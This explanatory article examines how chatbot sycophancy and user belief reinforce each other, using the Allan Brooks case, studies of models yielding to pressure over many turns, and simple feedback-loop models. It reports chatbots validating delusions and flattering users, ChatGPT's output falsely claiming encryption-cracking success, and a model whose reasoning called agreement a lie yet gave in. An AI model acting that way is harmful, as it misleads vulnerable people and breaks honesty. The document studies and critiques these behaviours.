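# Belief change as a property of the feedback loop between a person and a chatbot

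## What it means to place belief change in the loop

Some people form new beliefs after talking with a chatbot for many hours, and in a small number of reported cases those beliefs have been false, grandiose and harmful. One could explain such a case by a fault in the chatbot or an illness in the person. A third approach treats the two as a coupled loop, in which each one's output is the other's next input. On this view the loop produces the change in belief, much as a microphone and loudspeaker together produce a feedback howl. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls the process bidirectional belief amplification, in which user and chatbot each strengthen the other's expression of a belief. If the idea is right, nobody can fully explain a person's change of belief by inspecting the model's internals, meaning its weights (the numbers that training sets)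 and its activations (the values the network computes as it processes a text).

### The case of Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lives outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. Three weeks and 300 hours of conversation later, he believed he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption behind global payments, and he had written to warn the US National Security Agency. The New York Times obtained a full export of his chats and analysed a subset, starting from the day he asked about pi. DT Next republished the report as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

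Brooks's belief grew in steps. He remarked that physics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He suggested a vague idea about mathematics and time, and ChatGPT's next replies described it as revolutionary. When he asked for proof, ChatGPT produced a simulation that supposedly cracked industry-standard encryption. He then warned officials and security experts, but only one answered, a government mathematician who wanted evidence. ChatGPT told him the others were silent because the findings were so serious.

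Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times and got reassurance each time. He stopped believing the theory when he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that the chance of it being true was close to zero. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he had suicidal thoughts afterwards, and he is now in therapy.

### One turn of the loop

At midnight on the first day, eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional. The reply began "Not even remotely crazy," according to Futurism.

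After the question arrived, the software around the model assembled the context, the text the model takes as input. As Dohnány and colleagues explain in a technical primer, a chatbot's model receives the entire conversation history on every turn, along with system instructions and, in some products, material from a memory store. The context at midnight therefore held hours of conversation, including earlier replies that praised the theory. The software then ran the network on this text. Each run, called a forward pass, yields a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software picked a token, added it to the context and ran the network again, repeating these steps until the reply was complete.

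The reply Brooks read listed people without formal degrees who had "reshaped everything", including Leonardo da Vinci. Presumably his doubt eased, though this can't be confirmed from a chat log, which records only what people type. His next message developed the theory further, and that message and the reply before it became part of the context for the following turn.

Three lines of notation capture the turn. Write c for the context, r for the reply, b for the strength of the person's belief, m for the message and W for the weights, with t counting turns:

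- r(t) is a draw from P(reply | c(t), W)
- b(t+1) = U(b(t), r(t), e(t))
- c(t+1) = c(t) + r(t) + m(t+1), where m(t+1) depends on b(t+1)

U stands for the way this person revises a belief, and e stands for everything else that affects them, such as a friend's opinion, a night without sleep or an unanswered email.

The weights W have no time index t because training sets them before the conversation begins, and nothing a user types changes them during the chat. The context must therefore explain why ChatGPT's replies in the third week differed so much from its plain explanation of pi, leaving aside the randomness of each draw and any new version the company might have installed. Dohnány and colleagues describe this as adaptation in a model's activations rather than its weights. In Brooks's case, most of the context was ChatGPT's own earlier output, since he wrote about 90,000 words and received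 more than a million.

A chatbot's reply depends on the context and on the model's weights (W in the first line of the notation), which determine what the model does with that context. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a narrative review, overstates the role of context when it derives the probabilities of the reply "entirely from the active context window" and concludes that a context full of delusional content pulls the model into agreement. A differently trained model could respond to the same delusional text with an objection.

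The way the case ended seems to show that context can change a chatbot's response. Gemini rejected the theory when the first message summarized it. Reporters writing in DT Next then gave excerpts of the original conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asked each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. The reporters conclude that Gemini was able to break Brooks's belief in the theory because it had not been part of the earlier conversation.

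That is probably right, but the comparison is rough. Brooks's summary differed from the transcript in wording as well as length, and he may have used a different version of Gemini from the one the reporters tested. The reporters also supplied fewer than 20 messages each time. All of these are 2025 models, and later ones may behave differently.

Starting a new chat does not always clear the earlier context, either. The reporters say that in February 2025 OpenAI released a memory feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, pointed out that with this feature on, a new conversation still pulls in the old context. Reports of delusional chats seem to have risen at about the same time, but this is weak evidence that the feature contributed, because so many other things about ChatGPT were changing that spring.

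### Three explanations of one transcript

The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT persuaded Brooks. An entry in a public register of AI incidents, the OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), leans toward this explanation and lists inaccurate, overly flattering and uncorrected responses as contributing directly to the harm. The transcript offers plenty of support. When real programs made little progress in breaking the encryption, ChatGPT's output falsely indicated success, and Brooks, who had not graduated from high school, lacked the expertise to notice. Further evidence comes from his best friend, Louis, who was also drawn in. Louis followed the story through texts and screenshots, so the replies he saw did not depend on anything he had said. For him the loop was open, meaning the chatbot was not responding to him, but he did have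 a friend of 20 years vouching for the story.

Brooks may instead have developed his beliefs whatever the chatbot said. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the Times, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. Brooks was skipping meals and sleep, his ideas were racing, and he was using more cannabis, which can cause psychosis. Mania could account for 300 hours of typing even if the replies did little to encourage it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, in its title attributes the illness to the substance and the corroboration of the delusions to the chatbot. But Brooks says he had smoked cannabis for decades without psychological trouble, and the therapist he began seeing in July told the reporters that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional.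 The evidence that Brooks had no earlier mental illness is largely his own account.

*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of the users active in a given week, or about half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure alone cannot establish whether chatbots contributed, because some of these people would have fallen ill without one. To know how many, we would need the rate among similar people who do not use chatbots.

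The remaining possibility is mutual reinforcement, which fits the order of events in the transcript rather well. The story turned to codebreaking after Brooks asked for proof, and became a spy thriller after he wondered whether he had attracted unwelcome attention and the chatbot rated surveillance by a national security agency as "now probable". Neither party brought this plot to the first conversation. Vasan described the chatbot as an accelerant that turned a little spark into a full-blown fire, which is closer to mutual reinforcement than to illness alone. Even Brooks's doubts passed through the loop. He put his fifty-odd reality checks to a system whose context was full of the theory's supposed successes, so the answers were much weaker evidence than fifty separate opinions, and he got no opinion from outside the loop until Gemini's.

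The transcript alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, since under each of them Brooks and the chatbot could grow more extravagant together. Changing the chatbot's replies could distinguish them. Suppose Brooks had received equally flattering replies on the same theme that did not depend on what he wrote. His belief should have risen about as far if the cause was persuasion, but less if it was mutual reinforcement. Now suppose he had spent the 300 hours with a chatbot that gave the same sober assessment every time. If he was going to develop the belief anyway, he would still have done so. More than one explanation could also apply, since a person already on the edge of mania could be the person in whom the loop runs fastest.

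### A weak claim and a strong claim

"The explanation lies in the loop" can mean two things. The weak claim is that a model's internals can't fully explain why a person's beliefs changed. Someone who knew W completely and could read every activation could work out how ChatGPT was likely to respond to any message Brooks might send, but not which message he would send or how the reply would affect him. This claim is hard to deny but fairly trivial, because the text of a novel doesn't fully explain its effect on a reader either. It becomes interesting once someone measures how much of the change the internals leave unexplained.

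The strong claim is that a model's internals explain little about why some conversations spiral and others do not. If so, most of the difference would come from the person, or from how the person and the model happened to fit together, and changing the model would barely affect the outcome. This does not follow from the weak claim, because a loop needs influence in both directions. If a model's replies never shifted towards the user's beliefs, the amplification could not start, however suggestible the user was. A property of the weights can therefore be necessary for a spiral without being enough to explain it.

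The Brooks case provides little support for the strong claim. In April 2025, the month before he asked about pi, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so fawning that users complained, and within days the company said it had gone back to an earlier version. The users had not changed in that time. Claude and Gemini continued Brooks's story much as ChatGPT had, but this does little to support the strong claim, because all three models may well have the same tendency in their weights. The simulations, chat logs and experiments in the following sections bear on both claims, and a result that supports the weak one can count against the strong one.

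### The framework of Dohnány and colleagues

Dohnány and colleagues circulated their framework as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Mental Health* published it in March 2026. The nine authors include psychiatrists, neuroscientists and AI researchers, and three disclose positions at Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind. A theory that places part of the cause outside the chatbot could suit chatbot companies, though Dohnány and colleagues criticize those companies' current safety measures.

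Companies tune chatbots with human ratings of their replies. Raters, like other people, tend to favour information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias) and reasoning that leads to comfortable conclusions (motivated reasoning), so the training can reward agreement for its own sake. This produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or validate the user whether or not the facts warrant it. When a user brings a worrying belief to the chatbot, they receive fluent, confident support from what looks like an objective outside source, and the belief hardens. The user then states it more firmly, and the chatbot adapts its next reply to the firmer statement, which is now part of the context. According to this argument, the combination of human and chatbot tendencies creates risks "that neither humans nor chatbots would generate alone", and a list of chatbot limitations cannot explain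 them.

The step about training blurs the line between what is inside the model and what is outside it, because the weights already contain some human bias from people who rated replies long before Brooks opened a chat. So a slow loop runs through training and changes the weights, while a fast loop runs inside the conversation without changing them.

Dohnány and colleagues also argue, separately, that neural networks are opaque and that interpretability research is too young to show what a chatbot has learned. Better tools might one day remove that obstacle, but tools for reading the model would not show what the person contributes to the loop.

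Of the two claims, the paper supports the weak one. It criticizes explanations that consider only the chatbot's limitations, and several of its recommendations, such as benchmarks for sycophancy and guardrails that tighten when a user shows signs of vulnerability, make sense only if changes to the chatbot matter. Its evidence is modest, consisting of press reports, two authors' encounters with such patients in UK clinics, and a simulation in which a language model plays both the person and the chatbot. The authors call many aspects of the proposal speculative and do not know how common the process is.

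Dohnány and colleagues' title borrows a psychiatric term, *folie à deux*, for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Augustin and colleagues accept the comparison only as a metaphor, because in the classical picture a dominant partner passes on an already formed delusion, and a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on. Dohnány and colleagues had partly answered this objection, since by a chatbot's "belief" they mean only that it can play the role of someone who holds one. The part of the analogy that still holds is the pair's isolation, with nobody else present to object.

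### The amplification spiral

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin published their own hypothesis in a June 2026 narrative review in *NPP - Digital Psychiatry and Neuroscience*. They took its name, the "amplification spiral", from people who had lived through one. The spiral has three components. In linguistic alignment, the chatbot mirrors the user's vocabulary and sentence structure. In hyperpersonalized generation, it produces new content from the user's own ideas and history. Sycophancy, in their usage, is the stance of validating and never challenging.

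The authors insist on separating sycophancy from responses that add to a belief, and the Brooks transcript suggests why. Praising his idea as revolutionary is sycophancy, but the business plans with jobs for his best friends, the image of a force-field vest and the shopping links for a home laboratory go well beyond agreement because they added parts to the belief that he had not thought of. Augustin and colleagues describe a starker example from press reports, in which a user asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. The output listed supposed references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil.

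All three ingredients are tendencies of the chatbot, but each is a way of responding to a particular user, so the explanation does not lie in the model alone. A model's weights can carry the disposition to mirror, elaborate and validate, but the person supplies the material. The authors acknowledge this when they call user-side vulnerability a necessary complement to their account, which alone does not explain why only a minority of users come to harm. They also distinguish cases where the chatbot amplifies an existing illness from cases where it acts as a catalyst in someone previously healthy. For the catalyst cases, they look for parallels in conspiracy belief and cults more than in schizophrenia. Vasan and Brooks's therapist in effect disagree about which kind of case Brooks's was.

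Augustin and colleagues say that the spiral is an untested hypothesis. There is evidence for each ingredient separately, but none yet that they converge as the model proposes. They write that no reported case has established that talking to an AI caused a delusion. It remains unclear whether the chatbot triggered psychosis, amplified it or was merely drawn into it as it developed. They had little literature to work with. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, also from 2026, found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual and one a test of chatbots on scripted cases. Augustin and colleagues' table of key papers adds two large analyses of real conversations, both preprints at the time.

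## How each side responds to the other within a conversation

In this feedback loop, the chatbot's replies shift with what the person writes, and the person's beliefs shift with what the replies contain. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately, using a script, a second program or a simple rule in place of the side they were not measuring. They know much more about the chatbot's side because they can run thousands of test conversations on a model but can't ethically try to induce delusions in volunteers.

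### How the context shifts a reply

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question that assumed traffic lights sense waiting cars by weight. The first reply correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically. The user, played by another language model, kept insisting, and the twelfth reply agreed with the user. The network wasn't retrained between these replies, so the explanation has to involve the text that had built up in its context. Chance is unlikely to be the main reason, because DeepSeek's replies gave way about equally often at every setting when Tang and colleagues varied the randomness of its token selection.

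The user's framing can affect a reply even when the model isn't trying to please anyone. A language model learns to continue text, and text usually keeps the vocabulary and assumptions of what came before it. If a user asks how heavy a car must be to trigger traffic lights, an answer in kilograms fits the question, while a correction has to reject the assumption that weight matters. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much context alone can change a model's answers. They asked a model a question x, filled its context with other material c, and asked x again. They define a belief shift as a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where y is the answer and ∅ is an empty context. In one condition, the model only read material, up to 80,000 words of political writing. Afterwards, Grok 4's answers to political questions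 had changed sides 27.2% of the time and GPT-5's 13.5%.

An opponent in the conversation had a larger effect. When another model argued the opposite case for ten rounds by presenting information, GPT-5's stated position on moral and safety questions changed in 72.7% of cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 27.2%. Stated positions moved mostly in the early rounds, while the actions the models chose kept changing as the conversation went on. The gap between the two models shows how much the response to a similar context depends on the weights.

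Training on human ratings gives a chatbot a general tendency to side with the user, and the context determines which view it sides with. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe AI sycophancy as mainly reactive. A human flatterer may steer a conversation towards an opportunity for praise, but a chatbot typically flatters once the user has explicitly expressed a view or feeling. This is a conceptual argument that they did not test.

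Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, partly support it. They collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people and gave models different parts of that history. Models mirrored a user's viewpoint more only when they could accurately infer it from the context. Plain agreement rose most when the context included a memory profile of the user, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but some models also became more agreeable when the context was synthetic. So a longer context can make replies more agreeable even if it contains no information about the user.

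Once a chatbot has conceded something, its own earlier replies also push later ones in the same direction. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) treats a conversation as a chain of states and measures how far the behaviour in one reply carries over to the next. Refusals carried over most and invented facts least, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like the open models. The effect disappeared when the conversation was incoherent. A spiral like Brooks's is very coherent, with a single theme over three weeks.

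Successive replies might resemble each other only because the user and topic stay the same. Deleting the chatbot's earlier replies from the context tests more directly whether they influence later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports the results of doing this on mathematics problems revealed one piece at a time. Models do worse on these than when they get the whole problem at once, and deleting their earlier replies partly restored performance. In some failures, a detail that the model had invented early on stayed in the conversation for several turns and led to a wrong answer. The false success messages in Brooks's codebreaking programs could have had the same effect, since they stayed in the context as apparent results. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which also intervenes on a model's own history, finds that the effect depends on the turn, so some earlier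 replies matter more than others.

### Measurements over many turns

Tang and colleagues ran conversations of up to 25 turns on each of 100 questions with a false premise and 100 based on a stereotype. They count a conversation as collapsed when a reply asserts the false premise or stereotype as a general truth. The table gives the percentage of false-premise conversations that had collapsed by each turn. It includes 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the first reply failed to state the correct position.

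| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 |

On the stereotype questions, the figures at turn 25 ranged from 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tang and colleagues suspect that training explicitly penalizes models for endorsing stereotypes but includes nothing comparable to teach them to maintain a factual claim.

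The percentages in the table can only rise or stay level, because a conversation ends at its first collapse and counts as collapsed from then on. Their rise therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's resistance erodes over a long conversation. The share of surviving conversations that collapse in each block of five turns is a better guide. For GPT-5.6 Terra, that share was 25% in the first block and 27% in the second, then 15%, 11% and 17%. For Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 42% to 7%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse after the first block, when 86% of its remaining conversations collapsed within five turns. For the other models, a steady or falling risk at each attempt fits the numbers at least as well as gradual erosion. Some erosion may still be hidden, since the conversations that survive longest are presumably the ones where the model was firmest to begin with.

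A smaller comparison in the same study is more directly relevant to the feedback loop. When the user responded to each reply and could use the full range of tactics, 50% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's false-premise conversations collapsed within five turns, compared with 20% when the user's messages were scripted in advance. When the user still responded to each reply but was limited to the four strategies used in the scripts, the rate was 33%, so much of the gap comes from the variety of tactics. The remaining 13 points are a rough estimate of the effect of fitting each challenge to the previous reply, though the adaptive messages may also have been better written.

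When a model's replies abandoned the correct position, its written reasoning still contained that position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of question. In the traffic-light conversation, the model wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models were giving in to the user and had not lost the right answer. The model's position weakened after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 20% of appeals to logic. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so this is a correlation.

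Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that such conversations are close to continuous cross-examination. Their simulated users ask for advice or feedback and press their case more naturally over five messages and five replies. A conversation counts as a failure if any reply gives unwarranted agreement, praise or help. Across 390 scenarios, failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. The rates are high partly because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed.

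Pulipaka and colleagues say that sycophancy builds over turns, since 94% of the failures came after the first reply. But four of the five replies come after the first, so 80% of the failures would fall there even if they were spread evenly. The simulated users also apply more pressure as the conversation goes on, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the pressure from the effect of more turns.

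Pulipaka and colleagues' most useful evidence about where the explanation lies comes from changing the system prompt, the company's instructions at the start of the context. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%, with no change to the weights. It also made replies colder. On a separate set of scenarios, Gemini's rate of ignoring or misrepresenting what users had shared about themselves rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both warmth and accuracy avoided most of this side effect, though the researchers tuned it to their own scoring rules.

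Unlike the conversations above, those in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) are excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. The study gave newer models each excerpt up to a given user message, scored the reply and discarded it. The next test continued from the original transcript. This is an open-loop test, because the user's messages were already written and could not change in response to the new model.

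GPT-5.4 gave replies in the delusional category, which includes endorsing a delusion, 15.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. The improvement was not steady, since the older GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 32.3%. It also varied across companies, with rates of 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20. The original replies in the transcripts had a rate of 86.2%, but the researchers had picked those excerpts because they were harmful. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies and did far better when the researchers reran it on the same excerpts, so comparing a new model with the originals exaggerates its improvement.

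When Moore and colleagues included 350 more of the preceding messages in the context, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They also separated the effect of context length from that of similar behaviour in the chatbot's earlier replies, and found that an extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points. The influence of the chatbot's own earlier replies therefore doesn't explain the whole effect. They found no clear effect of length on sycophancy. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) uses a controlled script instead of real chats, and sorts the models' behaviour into four trajectories as the delusion escalates.

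### The audit of chatbot interfaces

Most of these tests reach the model through an API, a connection meant for programmers, while Brooks and nearly everyone else use an app or a website. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They tried 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and home-made science on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the API and the chat interface, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The language model Kimi K2 played the user, and research assistants copied the messages across by hand for the chat interface. Two research assistants graded every reply for behaviours such as pushback, escalation and reinforcing a delusion.

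ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. In the chat interface, it also suggested outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and the chat interface did worse, so researchers cannot simply apply a correction to API results. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) makes the same point about benchmark scores in general.

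OpenAI's documentation describes the API versions as the models behind the chat interface. If that is accurate, the differences came from something other than the weights, such as the system prompt, filters or software that redirects sensitive conversations to another model. These are part of the product rather than the model's internals or the user, so someone who could read every activation of ChatGPT-4o would still need to know about them.

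Within the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5, which still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The two models suggested outside help at similar rates overall, but these averages hide a difference in timing. ChatGPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent towards the end. ChatGPT-5's timing is clearly better for a user whose delusion grows as the conversation goes on.

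Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for the ChatGPT-5 API with an earlier benchmark's results from August. Harmful behaviour outweighed protective behaviour by about ten to one in August, but the ratio was roughly reversed in October, under the same model name. Any finding about "GPT-5" in this literature therefore needs to include the date the model was tested.

The audit covered just 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and its graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours). The researchers used temporary chats, which kept earlier conversations out of the context, so they could not test the memory feature that Toner thought important in Brooks's case. The models are also no longer current, since GPT-4o came out in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025. The large differences between conditions are probably real, but the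 exact ratios are unreliable.

### When both sides are chatbots

The feedback loop is easier to study when a second chatbot takes the person's place. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one arguing for and the other against. Most were small or inexpensive models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and tracked how the numbers changed over each conversation.

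When a model debated a copy of itself, conversations on different topics began in a shared region and then drifted to one typical of that model. Repeated runs ended in similar regions, as did runs in which neither copy had a side to defend. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, after the states that a physical system settles into from many starting points. In a well-known example, Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4 left to talk freely tended to drift through philosophy and mutual gratitude into a state it called "spiritual bliss". One proposed explanation is that each copy answered the other's warmth with slightly more warmth.

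Pairs of different models usually ended closer together than expected from their separate regions, by 23.6% on average. GPT-4.1 nano moved on average about two thirds of the way towards its partner's region, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about a quarter. Models also flattered more when paired with one of the more flattering models, such as GPT-4o mini, and commented more on the conversation itself when paired with Claude Haiku.

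A pair can converge in tone without either side becoming more convinced. Ko and Geiping had each model rate its own stance after every turn, and copies talking without assigned sides settled at a level typical of the model instead of growing more extreme. In mixed debates, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften towards neutral, while Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout. This counts against any simple version of bidirectional belief amplification in which pairing two agreeable systems is enough to make their beliefs increasingly extreme.

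Mixed conversations also ended well off the straight line between the two models' own regions. That could mean a pair produces something that neither model produces with its own copy, which would be a small example of a property of the loop. But chance differences between runs would look much the same, because runs can vary in many directions in a 384-dimensional space. A chatbot is also a poor substitute for a person who has hopes for the theory and loses sleep over it.

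### How a rational person can be misled

Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that the human side of the loop does not require vanity or wishful thinking. Their imaginary user reasons perfectly from one mistaken assumption about where the evidence comes from.

The user has seen some data d₀ and gives each possible explanation h a probability p(h | d₀). They pick one explanation, h*, and tell the chatbot about it. The chatbot answers with an example, d₁, and the user updates by Bayes' rule:

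p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Each explanation becomes more or less credible to the user according to how well it predicted the example. If the examples come from the world, then over many rounds belief concentrates on the true explanation, or on the closest one available. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its examples from p(d | h*), the distribution one would expect if the user's hypothesis were true. The hypothesis then tends to predict them well, so the user grows more confident in it. The right response would be not to update at all, because the chatbot would have produced the same examples whatever the truth was. The user does not know this and treats each example as independent evidence. The user can be misled even if every example is accurate, because the chatbot selected them to fit the hypothesis.

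Batista and Griffiths then prove that the probability of each explanation, averaged over a population of such users, does not change. They assume that people state hypotheses in proportion to their belief in them, so h* is a random draw from p(h | d₀). The chance of receiving a particular example d₁ is then the sum of p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀) over all hypotheses. That sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel in the average and leave p(h | d₀).

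Suppose 1,000 people each give theory A a probability of 0.7 and theory B 0.3. About 700 tell the chatbot that they favour A, and 300 that they favour B. The chatbot's examples are red 80% of the time for someone who favours A and 20% of the time for someone who favours B, and blue otherwise. Then 620 people see red and raise their probability for A to about 0.90, while 380 see blue and lower it to about 0.37. The average is still 0.70. If everyone keeps to the theory they first stated, after many rounds about 700 people are almost certain of A and 300 almost certain of B. A survey of average belief would find no change, even though nearly everyone had gone from uncertain to convinced.

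The result depends on how people choose what to say. If all 1,000 stated the theory they found more likely, they would all say A, and average belief in A would rise to about 0.80 after one example and keep rising. Whether or not average belief changes, the individuals become surer without learning anything about which theory is true.

### The experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. Most people think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot running GPT-5.1-Chat their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them a new sequence.

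The researchers varied how the chatbot chose that sequence. One group saw sequences that fit the rule they had stated, so someone who said "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12. A second group saw sequences that broke their stated rule but followed the true one, such as 2-8-14. A third group saw random even numbers from a list prepared in advance. A fourth used GPT-5.1-Chat with no instructions about choosing sequences, and a fifth used a version told to be enthusiastic and validating.

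Of those who saw random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 14.1% with contradicting sequences, 11.8% with the enthusiastic chatbot, 8.4% with confirming sequences and 5.9% with the unmodified chatbot. Confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming sequences and by 5.4 with the unmodified chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points with contradicting sequences and by 56.8 with random ones. The unmodified chatbot thus had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm.

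The effect on confidence is strong, but the evidence on discovery is more mixed. The difference between confirming and contradicting sequences, the most direct test of the theory, was not statistically significant. In the random group, 16.1% of participants dropped out before their final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Participants rated whichever rule they currently favoured, so a change in confidence was not always about the same rule. The task took about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer, which makes it very different from believing in a discovery of one's own.

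The random sequences were open-loop because they did not depend on what the participant said. The confirming and contradicting sequences did depend on it, so both were closed-loop, but confidence fell with the contradicting ones. Closing the loop therefore does not by itself make people more certain, because the direction of the response also matters. The chatbot's instructions set that direction in this experiment, except for the unmodified chatbot, where it came from training, the wording of the task or both. Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible reasons, including that the model treated a stated hypothesis as a request for support, that human ratings had rewarded agreement, and that a confirming example fits more naturally with the text before it. Their experiment does not separate these explanations.

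### What each half leaves undetermined

Tests of a chatbot have to assume something about the person. Tang and colleagues forbade their simulated user to concede, however good the reply. A real person who had heard three times that traffic lights detect metal might accept it, and then the model's tendency to give way at turn 12 would never matter. Moore and colleagues used real people's messages, but those people were mostly writing to GPT-4o. If GPT-5.4 had answered from the start, they might never have written many of the later messages. Its score of 15.6% describes how it responds to a spiral that began with another chatbot, and could be higher or lower than the rate at which GPT-5.4 would start one.

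The rational analysis has the opposite gap. Its chatbot responds to which hypothesis the user states but not to how firmly they believe it, so a user who is 60% sure gets the same kind of example as one who is 95% sure. The model can explain how a belief hardens, because the user grows more certain as confirming examples keep arriving. It can't explain escalation, because the user's hypothesis never develops into a grander one, as Brooks's did when an idea about mathematics and time grew into a belief about a threat to global payments.

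Predicting whether a small shift in belief will grow requires knowing how much the replies change when a person writes a little more confidently, and how much that person's confidence changes when the replies become a little more favourable. The studies here report failure rates for the chatbot and points of confidence for the person, usually from different tasks. A very sycophantic chatbot may have little effect on someone who discounts what it says, while a mildly sycophantic one could be enough to make the shift grow in someone who takes every reply as fresh evidence.

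## Loop gain, saturation and tipping points

Whether a small shift in belief grows also depends on how much of its earlier position each party keeps from one turn to the next. Together with each party's responsiveness to the other, that makes four numbers, and the smallest model of the loop combines them in two equations. In a new notation, h is the strength of a belief in the user's latest message, c is the strength of the same belief in the chatbot's latest reply, and a prime marks the value one turn later:

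- h' = r h + a c
- c' = s c + b h

Zero is the level to which each party would return if left alone. The persistence r is the share of the user's belief that carries over to their next message, and s is the share of the chatbot's support that carries over to its next reply. The responsiveness a is how much the user's belief rises for each unit of support in a reply, and b is how much the reply's support rises for each unit of belief in a message. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) call r entrenchment, s self-consistency, a reinforcement and b mirroring.

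### When a small shift grows

Suppose the chatbot's replies stay at a fixed strength c. The user's belief stops changing when h = r h + a c, which gives h = a c/(1−r). The division by 1−r appears because the user keeps part of every earlier rise, so the rises pile up. By the same argument, a user who holds steady at h brings the replies to b h/(1−s). One full trip round the loop therefore multiplies a small shift by

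G = ab / ((1−r)(1−s))

If the loop gain G is below 1, the shift shrinks with each trip around the loop and dies away, but if G is above 1, the shift grows. The condition for stability is therefore ab < (1−r)(1−s).

An exact calculation gives the same condition. If both strengths are multiplied by the same factor λ each turn, the two equations give (λ−r)(λ−s) = ab. The left side increases as λ rises above r and s, so the larger solution is below 1 exactly when (1−r)(1−s) is greater than ab. The condition stays the same if each reply responds to the user's newest message instead of the previous one, although growth is then faster.

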